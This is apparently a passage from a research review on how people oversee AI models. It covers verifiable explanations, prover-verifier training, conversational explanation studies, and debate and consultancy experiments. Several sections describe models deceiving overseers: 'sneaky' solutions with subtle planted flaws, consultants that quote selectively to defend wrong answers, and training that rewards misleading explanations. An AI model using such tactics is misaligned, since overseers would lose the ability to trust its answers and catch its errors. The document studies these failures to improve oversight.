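Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. They looked for experiments in which a person and an AI system together did better than either did alone. Of the 29 experimental tasks they list, 24 used explanations that didn't allow verification. In 21 of these, the pair failed to beat the better of the two. In the other three the pair succeeded, but people also succeeded when they saw only the system's recommendation and confidence score. In all five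 tasks with checkable explanations, the pair did better than either alone. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were available, so the pattern fits their theory but doesn't independently test it.

One of the five tasks was solving mazes. A program highlights a path to show that a maze has a way out. Anyone can check the path by tracing it, without knowing how the program found it. The check can only confirm that a way out exists, since a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

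Whether the model's evidence lets an overseer check its answer also depends on the task. If the question is which of three exits from a maze is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld suggest showing the shortest path to each exit. This would help a person working with an honest program, but a program with a reason to mislead could draw a needlessly long path to the nearest exit, and the overseer would have to search the maze for a shorter one to notice.

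A faithful explanation doesn't always help. For example, a program might label a film review positive and highlight the words that influenced it most, which praise the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what drove the verdict, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The same kind of highlighting works well when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the program marks a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia.

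### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to produce explanations that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones that most need an overseer.

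The team then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The large model writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that it finds convincing.
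3. The team adds the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and begins the next round.

By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the model solved substantially more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the team calls a legibility tax.

Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. Training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the model didn't become harder to fool. The team suspects that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the solutions, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures.

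The same training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. In later rounds, the sneaky solutions contained subtler flaws, such as a single sentence wrongly turned into an equation, and contractors caught fewer of them. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the finding about contractors comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

They also suggested leaving the model's own reasoning alone and training a second model to rewrite it as a clear proof, since pressure on the reasoning itself could lower accuracy or encourage a model to hide its intentions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tested this approach. A translator model rewrites a finished solution in a form that is easier to check, and the system loses no accuracy. The evidence for easier checking is only qualitative so far, and tests with people are left to future work. Even if those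 tests go well, the translator's proof may not show how the first model found its answer.

More capable models don't necessarily write reasoning that weaker readers can use. Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 openly available models and had two small models try to finish the problems after reading progressively longer portions of each text. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for how much its partial reasoning helped the small models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. Across all 12, there was a weak tendency for more accurate models to help less (a correlation of −0.39). The readers were language models, so the ranking might differ for people.

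### What follow-up questions add

An overseer who can reply to a model's explanation can ask for whatever is missing, so the model doesn't have to anticipate everything the overseer doesn't know. For example, an explanation that says only that some prime divides 8,051 is hard to check, but if the overseer asks which prime, the answer can be checked with a single multiplication. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a requested detail also takes less work than checking a complete argument.

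Like consistency checks, such requests don't always need a live questioner. Instructions could require the model to name a divisor from the start, so overseers need conversation only for gaps that nobody foresaw.

Controlled comparisons have so far found little benefit from conversation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; XAI stands for explainable AI) studied 306 people who each assessed ten loan applications. Participants decided whether an applicant was creditworthy, saw the prediction of a program that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. A second could also explore a dashboard of explanations, and a third could get the same kinds of explanation from a scripted chatbot. A fourth had a scripted chatbot that also referred to the participant's own reasons, and a fifth could question a chatbot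 built on GPT-4 in their own words.

The last two columns of the table cover cases where the participant and the program disagreed at first and one of them was right.

| Help with the prediction | Final accuracy | Agreement with the program | Adopted the program's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
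| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot using the participant's reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the effect on reliance was much clearer. Every kind of explanation made people agree with the program more often and abandon more of their own right answers. People using the GPT-4 chatbot abandoned significantly more right answers than those using the dashboard, although the team added the chatbot after registering their plan for the study. Chatbot users also spent the longest on the task and had the poorest grasp of which facts about an applicant mattered most to the program. According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding, but the planned test of that hypothesis found no significant difference.

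*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot built on an OpenAI language model with fixed written questions and answers. The 42 participants learned to predict bicycle rentals using a program that the team had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone could see charts of how the program used factors such as temperature and wind. The team then removed the chatbot and the written guidance and tested what people had learned.

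Participants in the chatbot group missed the true number of rentals by 101 on average, compared with 98 in the other group and 121 for the program. The chatbot group identified 34% of the program's weak spots, and the other group identified 31%. None of the differences between the groups was significant, and the preliminary results don't cover reliance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and participants made only modest use of the help. Kruschel and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which conversational tools helped people answer questions about a model faster and understand it better.

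In both experiments, the chatbots explained a separate prediction program, mostly by describing how different factors affected its output. Fok and Weld would expect such explanations to help little in any format, because knowing that income influenced a prediction doesn't show that the applicant will repay the loan. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that conversation alone improves judgment. They don't show whether it helps an overseer who asks for something testable, such as a divisor.

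### Explanations and undeserved trust

The loan experiment supports the broader objection that more explanation produces more trust whether or not the answer deserves it. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality. He et al. suggest that fluent explanations make people overestimate how well they understand a system. Undeserved trust is especially harmful when the overseer's verdicts become training labels, because training then rewards the explanations that misled the overseer.

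One remedy is to show people the evidence before the verdict, or without a verdict. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who saw only the Wikipedia paragraphs were right on 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 35% for participants who saw only its explanation. The paragraph readers did worse on the claims ChatGPT got right, and they took two and a half times as long. Participants who saw both the paragraphs and the explanation were right on 43% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong, even though they took as long as those who saw only the paragraphs. Having people record their own judgment first doesn't seem to be enough, since everyone in the loan experiment did so.

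Overseers can also ask the model for the case against its answer. In the fact-checking experiment, this raised participants' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right. Because ChatGPT was right on most claims, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, below the 74% for the one-sided explanation. When asked to support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, ChatGPT invented a ranking for him, and some participants believed it. In an earlier experiment, showing people arguments for two competing answers also did not improve their accuracy.

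The most promising approach is to ask the model for something that would fail a test if its answer were false, such as a divisor, a path through a maze or a quotation from a source the overseer trusts. The overseer can test these without believing the model's account of itself. But the overseer has to carry out the test, and many of the participants who had the Wikipedia paragraphs in front of them still accepted ChatGPT's errors. Their test was sometimes incomplete, because the paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. When nothing can be tested, the overseer has little to judge an explanation by except how convincing it sounds.

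## People questioning a fallible assistant

An overseer can both test a model's consistency and ask it to explain itself. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people could question an AI assistant however they liked before answering a difficult question. The assistant was often wrong, though nobody had instructed it to mislead them.

### The 2022 experiment

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. One task used four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from high-school, university and professional practice exams. The other used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Reading the story properly would take 15 to 30 minutes, so participants had to rely on the model, which had the full text, to find the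 relevant passages.

Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's context but left it on the participant's screen. After each question, participants were told the correct answer, which a real overseer would not be. They seem to have learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task.

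| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the best prompt, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the version that a scoring model rated highest. People using the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the model did with this method. The combined vote, which gave more weight to confident participants, scored higher still.

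These figures leave out one of the five participants in each task. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, better than the model under any prompt. Excluding them was reasonable because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model. But it leaves only four people per task, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help.

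The assistant also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above the accuracy of 75.4%. The combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and it was wrong on about a fifth of them.

### What participants asked

Conversations about MMLU questions averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. Participants found it useful to ask for specific facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Participants also cross-examined the assistant by turning each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset after each. They learned to trust its facts but not its long chains of reasoning or its arithmetic, and they often got better answers by asking for one step at a time. The assistant reliably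 changed its answer when they corrected it, which helped when they were right but also meant it went along with their misunderstandings.

On QuALITY, people asked the assistant for quotations and looked them up in the story. Even a paraphrase usually contained a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that they could search for. The assistant was less useful for interpreting a story, such as identifying its message, where it tended to invent details.

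The two tasks tested different kinds of oversight. QuALITY participants could check the assistant against a text they trusted, while MMLU participants had only their own knowledge and the assistant's other answers. The team collected participants' strategies from their transcripts and notes but didn't measure which ones improved accuracy.

Bowman and colleagues don't claim that conversation would be enough to oversee more capable systems. They point out that multiple-choice questions have clear answers and are common on the web, so the model already had some practice with them. Conversation also reveals only what a model will say when asked, and the team didn't train a model on the answers people reached. Most seriously, participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and they had little to check them against.

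### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations from this experiment and an unpublished replication. On MMLU, people who asked more were right less often, whereas one might expect the opposite if skilful questioning had produced the gains.

| Conversations | Average messages from the participant, right answers | Average messages from the participant, wrong answers |
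|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

Each additional message on MMLU was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer in the original data and 15% lower in the replication. People who sent more than one message, or who reset the conversation at least once, were also less likely to be right. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no significant difference.

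Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. This strategy can beat both the person and the model without any skill at judging the model's claims. Suppose people know the answers to 42.9% of the MMLU questions and guess among the four options on the others, which gives the 57.2% they scored alone. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right 57.2% of the time, they score

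42.9% + (57.1% × 57.2%) = 75.6%

The participants scored 75.4%. On QuALITY they scored 76.8%, while the same calculation gives 72.0%, or 77.3% with the model's score under the best prompt. This estimate is generous because it assumes that people always recognize what they know and that the model does just as well on the questions they find hard. It shows that participants could have reached their scores without any cross-examination, though it can't show that they did.

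The reanalysis can't show that further questions made anyone less accurate, because people probably ask more about harder questions and Recchia and colleagues report no control for difficulty. Their own explanation depends on people turning to the assistant mainly when they are unsure. All the participants in a task answered the same questions, so a better test would compare people who asked a lot about a question with people who asked little about the same one.

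In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), medical students chose which exam questions to discuss with GPT-4 Turbo. They were less confident about the questions they discussed, and the whole group had done worse on those questions beforehand. The model had also done worse on them, with 75.3% right compared with 90.1% on questions where students only looked at its answer. Long conversations can therefore go with low accuracy because the exam questions are harder, even if everything students ask the model helps.

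The transcripts don't fit pure deference very well either. The average participant sent about five messages per MMLU question, whereas someone who simply deferred could have asked once and accepted the reply. Participants were evidently trying to test the assistant, but it is unclear whether their tests improved the answers.

### Questions that participants could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues designed a new experiment in which people had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants questioned GPT-3.5. (One passage in the paper names GPT-4, but the methods section and appendix describe GPT-3.5.) When the team asked the model the questions directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

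A tutorial taught participants the strategies from the 2022 experiment and told them that the assistant was usually but not always right. They couldn't look anything up elsewhere, and they took about seven minutes per question.

Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's initial answers. The published figures imply the following breakdown.

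| The model's initial answer | Cases | Participants right after questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 473 (82%) |
| Wrong | 192 | 72 (38%) |
| All | 768 | about 545 (71%) |

Participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They ended up rejecting 38% of the wrong answers and about 18% of the right ones. But the model gave three right answers for every wrong one, so to beat it they had to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. They did so at only about twice the rate. With the same rejection rates, they would have raised the accuracy of a model that was right 60% of the time to about 64%. To improve on a model that is right 90% of the time, they would have to reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones. An overseer whose judgment stays the same will therefore stop adding accuracy as models improve.

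Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that when an AI system was better than people at a task, people working with it typically did worse than the system alone.

#### Conversations that corrected the model

The team read the 72 conversations in which participants were right even though the model's initial answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining information from different questions, or did both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, because of different wording or chance. Six participants learned nothing useful, four seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by asking an outside source.

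The 40 successes, about a fifth of the 192 wrong answers, are the best evidence here that questioning can expose errors to people who don't know the subject. There is no matching analysis of the roughly 100 cases in which the model's initial answer was right and the participant ended up wrong, so it isn't clear how often the questioning caused the mistake. The model may have changed its answer during some of those conversations, as it did in the 20 lucky ones.

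Recchia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. It scored 75% on these without such help and 84.9% with the most successful imitation. The participant imitated in that case had held unusually long conversations, which the team thinks worked by making the model reconsider its answer, much as a prompt to reason step by step does. Newer models that reason before they answer probably get much of this benefit without a human questioner.

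#### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before their conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the team found no significant benefit in the tests it planned in advance. In a further analysis, the team found that the arguments made people more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong, with no comparable loss in accuracy when it was right. The arguments also made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer. This left their stated probabilities less accurate overall, because the model was usually right.

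In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, such arguments did lower accuracy where the model was right. The participants here could ask follow-up questions, which may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different tasks and models.

### Research on the web

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues replaced the conversation with web searches. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then searched for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions to research that GPT-4 had written.

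One question was which of two Lojban sentences correctly translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and one suggestion on the list was to look up both. That was a good suggestion, but experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

The people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by accepting GPT-4's answers. After their research, participants were more confident in those answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Participants may have found support for one of GPT-4's claims and taken it as support for its conclusion.

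Ten other people researched the questions without seeing anything from GPT-4, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. The group is too small to show that GPT-4's answers did harm. But their results show that non-experts could find the evidence for many of the questions, and that GPT-4's answer added little for people who had 20 minutes and a search engine.

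### Newer models and better-informed people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people using either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, on 396 MMLU questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgments. When people first answered a question alone and then used a model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. On mathematics, however, people with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone.

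Poor questions caused many of these losses. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer, even though GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 trials when given the full question. GPT-4o told the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. People often left out essential information or asked a related but different question. As a result, users lost much of the stronger model's advantage. GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using Llama.

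The study also shows that the gap between people using a model and the model alone depends heavily on how researchers test the model. GPT-4o's scores differed from those of people using it far more when it had to reply with a single letter than when it could write out its answer. Researchers who use the single-letter score as a baseline can credit people with an improvement that comes from letting the model explain itself. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including a prompt that asked for reasoning.

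The medical students in the experiment by Sheffer and colleagues had more success. Thirty students each answered 50 questions on paediatrics and then chose which ones to discuss with GPT-4 Turbo. On the questions they discussed, the stronger partner's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.7% and the weaker partner's from 52.6% to 81.5%. The model was the stronger partner in 26 of the 30 pairs, so a typical student was more accurate after the discussion than the model had been before it.

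These students knew things that the model didn't. On the 106 questions where the stronger partner had low confidence, it was right 24.5% of the time and the weaker partner was right 67.0% of the time. In one conversation, a student supplied a rule about prescribing for children and the model corrected its answer. In another, a student who was right deferred to a model that was confident but wrong. The results support the idea that conversation helps when each side can fill gaps in the other's knowledge. They are less encouraging for an overseer who knows nothing the model doesn't, which was the position of most participants in the GPT-3.5 study.

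There seems to be no comparable experiment yet in which people freely question a model released in 2025 or 2026. Such models make fewer errors and contradict themselves less obviously, so the strategies that succeeded in 40 conversations with GPT-3.5 may work less well on them. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight protocol did better than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model.

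### Separating questioning from access to answers

These results show that people who know little about a subject give better answers after talking to a model that knows more, but not that asking questions caused the improvement. The 2022 experiment compared people who had no help with people who could ask anything, so the 18-point gain on MMLU includes whatever they would have gained from just reading the model's answers. In the GPT-3.5 study, everyone could ask questions, so it can't isolate the effect of asking them. Sheffer and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 76.7% to 90.8% where students saw the model's answer without discussing it, but the questions students chose to discuss were harder, so the gains with and without discussion aren't directly comparable.

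Two other studies suggest that the form of a model's help affects how useful it is. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact faulty step in a model's reasoning 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% with ordinary text. However, the graph changed the layout as well as adding interaction, and the study didn't test free questioning. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help with fact-checking on cases where the model was unsure. Some helped most when the model was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Another raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

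A suitable experiment would show everyone the model's answer and its best written explanation, then randomly assign each person's test questions to two conditions. The person could only study the explanation in one condition, but could also question the model in the other, within the same total time. The test questions would have to be hard enough that unaided people barely beat guessing, so that participants couldn't succeed by relying on what they already knew. Researchers would need to report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, and compare both conditions with simply accepting the model's answer.

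A third group could read the transcript of someone else's conversation before judging the answer. If these readers did as well as the people who asked the questions, the benefit would come from the information the questions brought out. Researchers could then give the same transcripts to the small model in a weak-to-strong experiment and see whether its labels improved too.

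## People questioning a model that argues for a wrong answer

The assistants in these experiments made mistakes, but nobody had told them to defend a wrong answer. The 2022 assistant reliably accepted corrections from participants. A model that aims to win the overseer's agreement would keep defending its answer, and it could choose replies that keep the overseer from finding the evidence against that answer. Researchers have studied this situation mainly through consultancy, in which a model argues for an assigned answer while a judge questions it.

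### Why consultants defend a wrong answer half the time

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives the consultant a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The researchers intend this as a worst case of RLHF. If raters can't tell true answers from answers that only sound true, RLHF rewards whatever sounds true, and a model may come to argue for falsehoods without being told to. Waiting for this to happen might produce very few cases, so the researchers create them on purpose.

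Having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time also makes consultancy comparable with debate, where one of the two sides always defends the wrong answer. In both, a judge who learns nothing from the exchange scores about 50%. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is also right only half the time.

The main criticism of this design is that it misrepresents a model that chooses its own answer. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time, and a judge who assumes each of its claims is as likely to be false as true will then be too suspicious. A model assigned a wrong answer may also argue less persuasively than a sincerely mistaken model, which believes what it is arguing. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect its title describes.

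### Judges questioning someone who has read the story

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, when language models argued badly, so they mostly had people play the part of a future AI system. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Experts read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension benchmark also used in the 2022 experiment, while the judge saw only a question about the story and two possible answers.

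In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. A consultant could write twice as much, to compensate for having no opponent. After each round, the judge wrote questions or comments, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. Judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy, so comparing the two shows what an opponent adds to questioning.

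| Who argued | Consultancies | Judge accuracy in consultancy | Debates | Judge accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 74% | 154 | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 87 | 78% |

The 10-point difference between human consultancy and human debate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy several months after the first debates and the participants changed over that time. With GPT-4, the protocols did not differ significantly.

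GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie but may still suspect one when they find none. Human consultants deceived judges much more often, in 40% of the sessions where they argued for the wrong answer.

The judges' questions often failed because the judges hadn't read the story and didn't know which passages to ask for. A dishonest consultant could quote passages that fitted the wrong answer and leave out those that contradicted it, though careful questioning did bring out the right evidence in some sessions. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In 24%, the consultant exploited a false intuition the judge held, and in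 20% the judge missed a clear argument.

Consultancies with a lone human expert also took longer than debates, averaging 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7. The scoring rule lowered a judge's score for each extra round and penalized confident mistakes heavily. Under this rule, the average judge in a human consultancy would have scored better by assigning each answer a 50% probability at the start and asking no questions.

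These results also show how much the even split matters. An overall accuracy of 74%, with 60% against dishonest consultants, implies about 88% with honest ones if the two groups were equally large. Suppose the consultant chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, while judges behaved as before. Their accuracy would be

(0.9 × 88%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 85%

This is slightly higher than the 84% for debate but lower than the 90% that judges would get by accepting every answer. The advantage of debate in this experiment therefore depends on consultants being wrong often. But the 60% figure doesn't depend on how often they are wrong, and it is the one that matters to an overseer who fears that a model is hiding an error.

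### Debates with and without the judge's questions

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with language models making all the arguments. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same total length limit. The arguing models could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

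The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The experiment had four versions.

| Version | Who asked the questions | Who gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A person reading the finished debate |
| Interactive debate | The judge | The same person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person reading the finished exchange |
| Interactive consultancy | The judge | The same person |

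People were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test without any arguments, they were right 60% of the time.

The two versions of debate come closest to isolating the effect of questioning, because they used the same arguing model and the same questions about the stories, and differed only in whether the judge could speak. Judges were equally accurate in both versions. Khan and colleagues call this surprising, since an interactive judge can direct the debaters to whatever seems most uncertain.

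The result doesn't show that questions are useless in general. Judges had little room to improve, since people who could read the whole story scored 89% on a broader set of hard questions from the same benchmark. The team expects that figure to be higher for its own selection. Judges could also speak only twice. Most importantly, each debater faced an opponent who knew the story and was looking for weak points. A judge who hasn't read the story may have few questions that the opponent wouldn't have raised.

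Consultancy has no opponent, so the judge's questions should matter more than in debate. Khan and colleagues didn't test consultancy without questions, but they compared people who questioned the consultant themselves with people who read GPT-4-Turbo's questions and the consultant's replies. They found no significant difference between the two groups. Overseers may therefore not need to ask the questions themselves, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest advantage for live questioners.

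Some evidence from model judges suggests that longer questioning helps. When GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant for up to six rounds, its accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less convincing, and Khan and colleagues suspect that the questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. The extra rounds also produced more evidence from the story, which may explain part of the improvement.

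Human judges failed for much the same reason as in the earlier study. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they couldn't get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. They often asked for evidence supporting the other answer and got none. An honest consultant would also have given none if the story contained none, so the judges couldn't tell whether the consultant was honest.

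#### What happens when the consultant becomes more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguing models were, for example by choosing the most persuasive argument from a larger or smaller number of versions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

The selection process didn't depend on which answer was right, so it strengthened arguments for both. In consultancy, the wrong side gained more. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so selection has more room to improve arguments for the false ones. In debate, selection helped the right side more, perhaps because that side had better quotations to choose from.

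A smaller test with human judges fits this pattern. People's accuracy depended less on the consultant's honesty when the consultant was Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, which suggests that weaker consultants had less influence. Debates between these models also helped people less than debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. This is worrying for plain questioning because an overseer who learns to question one model well may do worse with its successor, even if the successor is better at arguing but no more inclined to mislead.

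### Models that choose which answer to defend

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. It replaced the human judge with language models weaker than the consultant, and added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images to reading comprehension.

When the models were assigned answers to argue for, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the arguing models could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. When the models chose their own answers, judges were still less likely to accept a wrong answer in debate than in consultancy.

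Open consultancy lets the consultant choose which answer to argue for, which meets the objection to assigning one. But it makes the judge's skill harder to measure, because a judge can score well by agreeing with a consultant that is usually right. The informative cases are the few in which the consultant chose wrongly, and these will tend to be difficult questions. A useful experiment therefore needs both assigned and open consultancy, or at least separate results for the consultant's right and wrong choices.

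Of the three studies, only those by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues used human judges. All three used models from 2023 and 2024, so GPT-4's difficulty in defending wrong answers, for example, is weak evidence of what a current model can do.

### People and Claude Opus 4.5

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 decisions made by people across five conditions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant and as both debaters. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules.

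In one case, participants had to decide between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. The true account was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research into supersonic travel and then concluded that it wasn't viable. A model defending the false account also had to maintain throughout that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In one debate, it argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't really exist.

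Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence, went through three rounds of consultancy or debate, and then chose again. They were told not to look anything up. The numbers of changed answers in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right afterwards | 48.8% | 57.6% |
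| Changed from wrong to right | 16 people | 19 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 people | 4 people |
| Average confidence at first | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| Average confidence afterwards | 73.4 | 67.9 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the small decline after consultancy was not.

The implications for questioning depend on who questioned the consultant. The paper doesn't say outright whether the human participants did. But it describes the judge in consultancy as the one who asks questions, and it mentions that the consultancy sessions ran on oTree, the platform on which other participants held live chats. So the consultancy participants very probably questioned Claude themselves, whereas those in the debate condition read a finished debate and asked nothing. If so, only the participants who couldn't ask questions improved. If the consultancy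 participants instead read someone else's questions, their result isn't evidence about live questioning.

After consultancy, participants gave up 18 of their 41 right answers (44%) and corrected 16 of their 39 wrong ones (41%). One would expect such similar rates if participants tended to follow the consultant, which argued for the right answer only about half the time. After a debate, they gave up only 4 of 38 right answers (11%) and corrected 19 of 54 wrong ones (35%). Consultancy also raised participants' confidence by 16 points without improving their average accuracy.

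The evidence for debate is weaker than these contrasts make it look. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so it had more room to improve, and its final score of 57.6% is within the range that 92 people could reach by guessing. Two other groups in the study also read debates before discussing them with others. Across the three groups, the 324 people went from 48.5% right to 58.6%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

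Besides the opponent, the two conditions also differed in argument length and pay. Each turn had a limit of 100 words, so debate readers could see twice as much of Claude's argument as people in consultancy. Michael and Khan and their colleagues had avoided this imbalance by giving the consultant more space. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, which may have affected how carefully people worked. Carro and colleagues report no direct statistical comparison of the two protocols with human judges. Chance could easily account for the nine-point gap in final accuracy between groups of this size, so the difference in how people changed their minds is better evidence.

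### Conversation as a means of persuasion

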